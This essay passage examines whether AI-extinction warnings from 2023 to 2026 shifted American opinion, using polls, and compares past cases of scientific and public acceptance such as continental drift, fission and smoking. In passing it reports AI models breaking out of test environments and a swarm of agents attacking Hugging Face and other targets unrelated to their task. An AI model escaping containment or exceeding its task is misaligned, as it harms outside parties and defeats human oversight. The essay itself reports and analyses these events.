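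The same poll repeated one question from mid-April, about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. If you picked one American at random from each date, the one from June would be more worried 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Hinton had also left Google at the start of May to speak freely about AI's dangers, so several weeks of warnings added at most this tiny amount of worry, unless something else was reducing it.

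The comparison has two weaknesses. Rethink Priorities asked its question only three days after the statement came out, before everyone could have heard of it. Also, someone who had just begun to fear extinction in 2060 could truthfully say that AI didn't worry her in daily life.

Answers about the likelihood of extinction from AI differed much more between the same two polls, but they aren't directly comparable because the researchers replaced a verbal scale with a request for a percentage. In April, an estimated 66% of Americans said extinction was "not at all likely". In June, half gave it a probability of 15% or more by 2100. Someone who calls extinction "not at all likely" may still answer 5% or 10% when asked for a number. The June answers also varied widely, with an average of 26% and a most common answer of about 1%.

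Agreement with the statement seems to have risen from 59% in early June to 70% in July, but a different organisation ran the July poll, and it surveyed voters rather than all adults. YouGov asked the same question about extinction in April and November 2023, and slightly fewer Americans were concerned in November. Pew found that general unease about AI rose a lot that year, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time.

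### Why a quarter of Americans disagreed

The researchers later asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the comments of people who disagreed by reason, and some people gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
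| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |

The most common objection was to how the statement ranked AI against other risks. Many people thought it excessive to put AI beside nuclear war, and others wanted governments to deal with climate change first. Someone could object to the ranking and still think AI might destroy humanity, so not all of the 26% who disagreed were disbelievers. Younger people who disagreed objected to the ranking more often than older ones (43% versus 28%). This may partly explain why so few Harvard undergraduates endorsed the statement a year later.

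One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". People can stop believing a prediction when its date passes and it hasn't come true. Another respondent couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. People who reasoned like this were judging AI by what they had seen it do, so a more capable product might have changed their minds, but another open letter would not have.

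### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. If people take cues from their own party's leaders, having signatories from both parties should have helped to raise concern among Republicans and Democrats.

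The survey the institute sponsored that year came before the statement, so it can't measure the statement's effect. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is again the best available comparison. Concern was only two points higher in April 2026 than in June 2025, which could be chance. It could also have risen briefly in October and fallen back by April.

### One week in September 2026

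The largest reaction was to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was not a prominent expert. He worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

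*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument more fully. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

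Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low, a qualification many headlines left out.

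Hubinger's figure was well above what most AI researchers say. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, over a period much longer than a decade. Hubinger was giving his personal view, but people who saw only the headline could easily have thought it was the field's view.

Coxon's announcement got 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Fewer people than that must have seen it, since X can count one person several times, and many of those who did live outside the United States. Politicians responded almost as fast. By Wednesday afternoon, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Don Beyer had said he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had strongly favoured racing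 China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

These reactions are easier to trace to the warning than poll changes are, because some of the politicians mentioned it. But most of them already held similar views. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned, and Representative Ted Lieu was renewing an old proposal for an AI "kill switch". Cruz, however, seems to have moved at least partly away from his earlier position.

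The company heads spoke on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
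2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that they agreed with his concerns. Altman also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) links that decision to his concerns about safety.

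President Trump disagreed from the start. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 11 September that he said he had no concerns about extinction. Two days later he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). By the 15th he was calling the fears a "hoax" and attacking Amodei (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

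Altman and Amodei had already warned about extinction when they signed the 2023 statement, and earlier that year Musk had signed the open letter that called for a pause. The new elements were an accusation from inside the companies and a call by their heads to slow down. Amodei wrote that a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task.

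### The polls that followed

Public First polled Americans for *Politico* about the danger from AI on 13–15 September, while Trump and the company heads were still arguing (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026)). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared on 18 September and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed on 8 October (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

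| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for *Politico* | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| CBS News | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% were concerned |
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |

The 63% in the *Politico* poll combines the 17% who thought a disaster "almost certain", the 20% who called the risk significant and the 26% who called it moderate. The question mentioned no date, and one person might call a 5% chance a moderate risk while another might use the phrase for a 40% chance. So the poll shows that most Americans thought the danger was real, but not that they expected a disaster soon or ranked it above their other concerns.

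In April, YouGov found that 45% of respondents were concerned that AI *would* end the human race, and Quinnipiac later found that 73% were concerned that it *could potentially threaten* human survival. The 28-point difference doesn't show that concern rose by that much, because Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat, which is much easier to be concerned about.

The same mistake can also make opposition appear to fall. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late September the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The figure was 64% in a 2025 survey sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, but that survey covered all adults, and the 64% combined people who wanted no superhuman AI at all with people who would accept it once developers had confirmed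 it was safe.

In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed since March. The summer's incidents with AI agents, Coxon's resignation and the company heads' call for a slowdown all came between the two polls. If these events had made people more hostile to AI in general, the answers should have changed.

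However, the question was about day-to-day life, as in Rethink Priorities' 2023 comparison. An extinction warning is least likely to change answers to that kind of question, because people can find AI useful at work and still come to fear what it will do in ten years. The two comparisons are therefore good evidence that the warnings did not change everyday attitudes to AI, but weak evidence about whether they increased the fear of extinction.

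In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves, which was the risk Coxon and Hubinger had described.

### Harris voters and Trump voters

In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The gap was wider on pausing development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favoured. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

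The theory of elite cues predicts gaps like these when a president calls a danger a hoax. But the gaps may predate Trump's remarks, because YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives had been moving apart since 2023. Without earlier answers to the same question from the same groups, nobody can tell how much of the difference Trump caused.

His dismissals hadn't persuaded most of his voters by mid-September, but they had heard him for only a few days, and other Republicans were saying different things. Cruz had called the risks frightening. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei he would support them if they decided to slow down, but he didn't believe their motives were purely altruistic.

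### Other possible causes

Even if concern about extinction did rise in September, the experts may not have caused the rise. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)). People who had dismissed the 2023 statement because AI "wasn't a threat yet" could have reconsidered because of these incidents rather than anything an expert said.

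The incidents also helped prompt the warnings, since Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for speaking. The public and the experts could have been reacting to the same event, in which case his essay would have caused only part of any rise in concern just after it.

But most people had apparently not heard about the incident at the time. When Engagious described it to focus groups in August, it was news to most participants. Some Americans probably learned of it only in September, when Coxon's resignation made AI front-page news. If so, the experts' influence on them is hard to separate from the incident's, because they heard about the incident through the experts' warnings and it served as the evidence for those warnings.

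Worry about jobs is another possible cause. VandeHei and Allen note that until September the backlash against AI was mostly about tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres. Those complaints continued after 8 September. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One interviewee, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* but said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He and someone who fears extinction could both tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast.

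The congressional elections were also less than two months away when Coxon resigned. Candidates were already arguing about data centres, and voters may have judged AI partly by what they thought of the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but people who dislike a president tend to disapprove of his handling of most things.

Worry about extinction was already growing. It rose eight points in YouGov's polls between March 2025 and April 2026, so a higher figure in the autumn might only have continued that trend.

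### November, votes and protest

The AP-NORC poll came out in early October, so neither it nor the earlier polls can show whether people were still as concerned in November. After the warnings of 2023, YouGov's measure of worry about extinction fell ten points in about 20 months. A similar decline would have been a reasonable guess if nothing else had happened in the autumn of 2026.

If concern stayed high, other events might be the reason. OpenAI released its AI-written mathematics papers on 6 October, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The company heads also kept up their campaign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. According to Zaller's theory, concern should last as long as such messages stay in the news.

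There is only slight evidence that the warnings changed votes. Just before the election, Mousicos suggested that fears about AI could influence the result. After the election, the AI policy publication Transformer said in "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups in favour of AI safety had done well. These groups choose which races to enter, however, so their success doesn't show that voters cared about extinction. Data centres may have been the deciding issue in the local votes.

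Protests seem to have stayed small. A photograph published with the AP-NORC results shows "a small group of people" holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. By comparison, Coxon's announcement was viewed 142 million times. Attending a protest takes much more time than reading a post. Worried people may also not know what to ask for, or may think protesting would make no difference. The Minnesota truck driver said there was nothing he could do to control AI.

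People with direct power over AI acted fastest. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would delay its share sale, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He introduced the bill later that month, but it hasn't become law.

### Believing the insiders and distrusting the companies

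In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Two weeks later, 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both figures describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans must think the warnings are sincere but still distrust the leaders.

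This is consistent, because people can believe that Amodei is really afraid of AI without trusting him to build it. Believing him can even be a reason to distrust him, since a person who sells a product he thinks might kill everyone doesn't sound trustworthy. VandeHei and Allen describe the obvious response to the companies' warnings as "Then why are you racing to build it?" Coxon's message was that the companies were acting irresponsibly, so anyone he convinced should have trusted them less.

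People also tend to believe a speaker who has something to lose. Coxon gave up his job and left the industry, and he insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Company heads have a harder time being believed, because sceptics have long suspected them of exaggerating AI's dangers to make their products seem all-powerful. Sacks suggested another motive, the fear of huge compensation claims if a company's AI helped cause a damaging cyberattack. It is plausible that Coxon was more convincing, but this is only a guess, because no experiment has compared an employee who resigns with the head of the company.

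Hubinger can be sincere and still be wrong. People who think AI may be dangerous are more likely than others to take jobs in AI safety, where they work with colleagues who agree. VandeHei and Allen describe employees who spend nights and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Hubinger's 10% may sound moderate in such a group. But these employees also use new models weeks before the public does and see early results from models that are months away.

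In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepts Amodei's warning but rejects his authority. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so he takes Amodei's essay as a reason to stop giving Amodei so much power.

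Most Americans seem to want a similar arrangement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 77% wanted companies to slow down or to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

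## Historical evidence: how quickly scientists accept a new claim

The polls and experiments on AI cover a few years at most, but historians can follow older scientific disputes from the first proposal to general acceptance. The physicist Max Planck concluded from disputes he had seen that a new scientific truth wins not by persuading its opponents but because they "eventually die, and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it".

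People now call this remark Planck's principle, and it can be used to predict how fast a field will accept a new theory. Suppose scientific careers last 40 years, ages are evenly spread, every newcomer accepts the theory and nobody already in the field changes their mind. A quarter of the field would accept the theory after ten years and half after 20. If a field changes much faster than that, people in it must be changing their minds.

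*Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a paper on plant physiology, quotes Planck's complaint that his 1879 thesis on thermodynamics had no impact on physicists and that none of his teachers saw its significance. But the sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that, by Planck's own account, his ideas won general acceptance in little more than ten years. One leading opponent, Wilhelm Ostwald, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older. Planck's quantum theory of 1900 took eleven years to win final acceptance, according to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, quoted in Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020).

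### British scientists and Darwin

Charles Darwin similarly wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and placed his hopes in young ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this prediction in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by tracing what British scientists wrote about evolution in the ten years after Darwin's book was published. The sample included 78 scientists, according to Hektoen International.

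About three-quarters of the scientists had accepted by 1869 that species evolve. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Those who had still not accepted this after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had, so Planck was partly right about the last opponents. But among the scientists who changed their minds, the younger ones had not done so any sooner than the older ones.

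These scientists had accepted evolution, but not necessarily Darwin's explanation of it. In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887), Darwin's ally Thomas Henry Huxley wrote that nobody doubted the great significance of natural selection, "whether the full potency attributed to [it] is admitted or not". Many biologists did not accept that it was so powerful. By 1880 almost all biologists accepted evolution, but natural selection then lost ground to rival explanations and became the standard account only in the 1930s and 1940s. Darwin's case can therefore be cited as a precedent for either quick acceptance or a delay of 80 years.

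### What happens after a funeral

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used a computer program to find other papers on the same topic, and treated each group of papers as a small field. They compared 3,076 of these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

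After a star scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise grew over time and fully offset the collaborators' decline after five years. Most of it came from people who had hardly worked in the field before, not from the star's old rivals. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, far more than their total output.

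Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in his or her own field. The stars had not kept them out by controlling funding or journals. In the last five years of their lives, only three of the 452 stars sat on a government funding panel, and only three edited a journal.

Because the study counted papers and did not measure opinions, it is good evidence about who enters a field but provides little evidence about who changes their mind. The star's collaborators may have kept their earlier beliefs, and the newcomers' work did not generally overturn the accepted view. The newcomers' total output did not rise, since they had moved over from other topics. An eminent sceptic of AGI could similarly discourage people from working on it without affecting how many of them think it possible.

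A study described in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education found that younger scientists are more tolerant of novelty in their work. But trying out an idea is different from accepting it, and a young researcher may try a new idea because she has less invested in the alternatives.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and Wegener showed that the rocks and fossils on the two sides also match. He also had evidence that ice had once covered parts of South Africa, Brazil, India and Australia while the northern hemisphere was tropical, which was hard to explain if the continents had always been where they are now.

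Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift, and Americans were especially hostile. They could explain the matching fossils on separate continents by supposing that land bridges had once linked the continents and later sunk. There was no other evidence for these bridges, but the explanation did not require changing the rest of geology. One American complained in 1928 that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to forget everything they had learned in 70 years and start again. Few of those who rejected drift worked on the southern hemisphere, where much of the evidence was, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*.

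Historians disagree about how much it mattered that Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. The physicist James Trefil says Wegener's theory conspicuously lacked a mechanism. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of the debate, calls this the most serious objection of the time, because the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak. In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes calls the standard explanation, that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, false. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, and that these currents carry the continents along. Many geologists read and cited him, and his account is close to the modern one, yet American opposition did not soften.

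Oreskes instead blames American geologists' existing commitments to certain methods and a model. They thought good science weighed several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have started with his conclusion. Drift also conflicted with their successful model of how mountains balance on the material below. They also used the present as a guide to the past, for example by inferring ancient climates from fossils, and such inferences would be unreliable if continents had moved.

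She is probably right that a mechanism alone could not have saved the theory. But Holmes could not show that his currents existed, so sceptics could read his work with interest and still withhold judgment.

Expert endorsement did not lead most geologists to accept continental drift either. Reginald Daly, a professor of geology at Harvard, defended the theory in the 1920s and urged his American colleagues to adopt it, but few did. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a full survey of the evidence in 1937, but it had little effect in North America. By the 1940s the theory had few followers.

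In the 1950s, physicists who studied magnetism in rocks found new evidence. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, so old rocks show where they were when they formed. A group in London under Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate, concluded that India had moved about 7,000 kilometres north. A rival group under Keith Runcorn thought at first that the magnetic poles had moved. When the group compared European rocks with American ones, it found a mismatch that would disappear if the two continents had once been joined, and Runcorn accepted that the continents had moved.

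Most geologists did not follow him. One historian thinks they knew too little about rock magnetism to appreciate the result, and another thinks they were waiting for the specialists to agree. Economists and voters are in much the same position when they hear AI researchers argue about superintelligence.

### The winter of 1966

In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. The British geophysicists Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. The Canadian Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

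In April 1966 Walter Pitman overwhelmed an audience at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union with measurements showing remarkably symmetrical magnetic stripes across a ridge in the South Pacific. That November, Lynn Sykes confirmed another prediction of the theory of sea-floor spreading, about how the sea floor moves along fractures between the ridges. Most American scientists believed in fixed continents until that winter, but by the spring a reaction against that view was well under way. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* describes a profession split in April 1967 between those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who did not yet think it proof. By the early 1970s plate tectonics, which treats the Earth's surface as a set of moving plates, was the unifying theory of the field.

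According to Trefil, the whole conversion took less than five years. At the rate in the earlier example, only about an eighth of the profession would have been replaced in that time, so most of these geologists must have changed their minds.

How long scientists take to accept a claim depends on when you start counting. Geologists accepted Wegener's central idea, that continents move, more than 50 years after he proposed it, about ten years after the first magnetic evidence for it, and a year or so after the measurements that most of them found decisive. They accepted it in a modified form. Wegener thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, whereas in plate tectonics they move along with it.

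Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each accepted that continents move. The few who had accepted it by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not, the opposite of what Planck would have predicted. Younger scientists were quicker to accept it only after opinion turned in 1966. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that the older scientists' job security let them accept an unorthodox view. Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75 when he left Google to warn about AI, fits this pattern, but he is only one person.

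In a survey published in 1978, Matthew Nitecki and colleagues asked geologists when they had accepted the theory. By then a large majority had. Surveys like this rely on memory, and people who accepted the theory late may remember accepting it earlier than they did. Messeri's method avoids that problem, but it misses anyone who changed their mind without publishing on the subject.

Some geologists may also have accepted plate tectonics because other geologists did. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* quotes the geologist Ursula Marvin, who wrote in 1973 that a "spectacular bandwagon effect" had swept up most earth scientists. Pitman's data were decisive for specialists in sea-floor magnetism, but the best evidence for someone who mapped fossils in Ohio may have been that those specialists had suddenly stopped arguing. This looks like one of Granovetter's chain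 reactions, except that new measurements started it.

### Nuclear energy

Nuclear energy is a closer parallel to transformative AI, because the claim was about a technology that did not yet exist. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". His doubt was reasonable, because when physicists fired protons at atoms, very few hit a nucleus, and the process used far more energy than it released.

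In London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and began looking for a way around the problem. Because neutrons have no electric charge, they enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and the energy released would multiply. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934, but he did not know which element would work. His argument was then similar to I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, in that each was sound if a certain thing could exist, but nobody had yet found or built it.

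Scientists nearly had the evidence for nuclear fission four years before it was discovered. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces instead, but hardly anyone followed this up. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, and Frisch confirmed it with a physics experiment in January 1939.

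Physicists accepted fission within weeks. Niels Bohr brought the news to the United States, where it was announced at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939. Within days, several American laboratories had repeated the experiment. Luis Alvarez recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer first said fission was impossible. When Alvarez showed him the signals on a screen, Oppenheimer took less than 15 minutes to accept it and start speculating about power and bombs.

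Physicists took longer to accept that fission might lead to a chain reaction or a bomb. In the spring of 1939, experiments in Paris and New York showed that fission releases extra neutrons, which a chain reaction requires. Bohr still doubted that a bomb was practical, because only a rare form of uranium splits readily and separating it would take an enormous industrial effort. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. According to Szilard, Fermi explained that he meant about 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Early in 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare uranium than people had assumed. Fermi's team achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

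Rutherford was right that the method he knew would not produce useful atomic power, but wrong to conclude that such power was out of reach. A researcher today who doubts that scaling up existing methods will produce general intelligence could make the same mistake. Rutherford's example can't show that she is making it, because many eminent scientists have dismissed technologies that really were unworkable.

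### Why some claims spread faster

| Claim | First serious proposal | Key evidence | When most specialists accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species evolve | Before Darwin, who published in 1859 | Many kinds, which Darwin assembled | By about 1869 in Britain |
| Natural selection is the main cause | 1858 | Genetics, from 1900 to the 1930s | 1930s and 1940s |
| Continents move | 1912 | Sea-floor measurements, 1966 | 1967 to the early 1970s |
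| Uranium nuclei can split | 1934 | Experiments, December 1938 and January 1939 | Early 1939 |
| A chain reaction can release usable energy | 1933 | Extra neutrons, 1939, and a working reactor, 1942 | Between 1939 and 1942 |

Decisive evidence best explains when scientists accepted a new claim. Geologists and physicists both changed their minds soon after a measurement that the old view gave them no reason to expect. Acceptance also came faster when many people could check the result themselves. Any laboratory with a neutron source could repeat the fission experiment in a day or so, while few geologists in the 1950s could judge a claim about rock magnetism.

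A known mechanism seems to matter less. Biologists accepted evolution while they were still arguing about its cause, and geologists continued to reject continental drift after Holmes had supplied one. Hess's mechanism eventually helped because it led to predictions that researchers could test from ships.

Scientists probably also accept a claim more slowly when it threatens their existing careers, though this effect is hard to separate from the strength of the evidence. Most physicists could accept fission without any harm to their careers, and it gave them a new subject to work on. A geologist who accepted continental drift, however, had to accept that her textbooks, and perhaps some of her own papers, were wrong. Messeri's finding about older scientists supports this explanation, but only a handful of people in his sample converted before 1964.

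These cases are a biased sample, because people remember them as examples of claims that turned out to be true. A list of claims that experts rejected and never accepted would be much longer than the table above. In March 1989, for example, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce it, and most physicists had dismissed the claim within months. Comparing a doubted prediction about AI to continental drift assumes that the prediction is correct, which is the point in dispute, because a hopeless theory in 1930 could have had as few supporters as continental drift did.

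### When the claim is a forecast

Wegener claimed that the continents had already moved, so scientists could test his claim by measuring evidence on the sea floor, but nobody can yet measure the effect of superintelligence on the economy of 2045. If scientists change their minds quickly only after decisive evidence, most of them might not accept a forecast until it has nearly come true.

The nuclear case suggests that scientists can come to accept a forecast in stages. Physicists could not observe a bomb in 1939, but they could test whether uranium splits, whether it releases neutrons, and whether it releases enough of them to sustain a chain reaction. Each result removed one reason for doubt and left the others. Some of the steps towards transformative AI can be tested in the same way, as mathematicians found in October 2026, and people can also measure how much AI speeds up AI research.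 For the later steps, such as the effect on economic growth, there is no evidence equivalent to the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.

Without a decisive test, the arrival of new people may matter more than existing people changing their minds. Sobchuk and Beheim call the evidence for Planck's principle mixed, partly because some studies count people who enter a field and others count people who leave. They examined the topics of more than 23,000 works of fiction, a field where no experiment can settle what to write about. Changes in who was writing explained more of the shift in topics than changes in what individual authors wrote about, and newcomers had almost twice the effect of departures.

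Newcomers can change the majority view in a growing field even if no existing member dies or changes their mind. Suppose a field grows by 20% a year, every newcomer believes that AGI is near, and none of the existing members ever do. Believers will be in the majority in less than four years, compared with 20 years in the field of constant size. AI has attracted many new researchers, and some of them chose it because they already expected it to change the world. Part of any rise in belief among AI researchers could therefore come from recruitment rather than persuasion.

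## Historical evidence: how quickly the public follows

A research field can change its majority view by recruiting believers, but the population of a country turns over too slowly for that. If adult life lasts 60 years and ages are evenly spread, about 17% of adults die in ten years and are replaced by young people. Even if every new adult accepted a claim and everyone who died had rejected it, acceptance would rise by only 17 percentage points in a decade, so any faster rise must include some people changing their minds.

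Measuring the lag between experts and the public requires knowing when each group came to accept a claim. Pollsters have often asked the public about famous scientific claims but have rarely asked experts, so the date used for experts is usually that of an official report. The date for the public can depend heavily on how the pollster worded the question.

### Smoking and lung cancer

The first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects decades of polls on the subject. By June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard or read that cigarettes might cause lung cancer, but only 39% thought they did. The table shows Americans' answers when Gallup asked whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

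| Date | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% | 29% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 24% |
| July 1958 | 44% | 30% |
| June 1959 | 55% | 22% |
| June 1962 | 47% | 24% |
| July 1963 | 53% | 22% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% |
| May 1971 | 71% | 16% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 3% |

In 1957 the American Cancer Society published a report on the dangers of smoking. 77% of Americans heard about it, but the share who believed that smoking caused lung cancer fell by six percentage points over the following year. The US Surgeon General also said in 1957 and 1959 that heavy smoking caused lung cancer, with little effect, according to Peninsula Daily News. Belief rose and fell for six years without any lasting gain. This fits Zaller's theory that opinion follows the messages in the news and slips back when they stop.

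In 1954, cigarette companies tried to keep people unsure by placing a full-page advertisement in hundreds of newspapers, arguing that the research was inconclusive. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, reports that the six largest manufacturers also set up a research committee that year, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. About a quarter of Americans still had no opinion in 1963. Nobody knows how many of them would have been convinced without the campaign, since more than four in ten adults smoked and had their own reasons to hope the research was wrong.

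In January 1964, a committee appointed by the Surgeon General published a review of the evidence and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By March, public belief in the link was nine points higher than it had been the previous July, and this time it kept rising. Between 1954 and 1964 it rose by 23 points, more than population turnover could explain, so many people had changed their minds.

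The 1964 report may have had a lasting effect because the government kept repeating its message, for instance by requiring a warning on every packet from 1966. Canada provides a rough comparison. Belief there was 54% in June 1963, almost the same as in the United States, but only 58% in 1971, when the American figure was 71%. But the Canadian polls had only about 700 respondents each, and a much larger survey in 1972, with slightly different wording, found 70%.

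The lag depends on when experts agreed. If they agreed in 1957, the public took six years to reach a lasting majority. If we date their agreement to the 1964 report, most of the public was already convinced.

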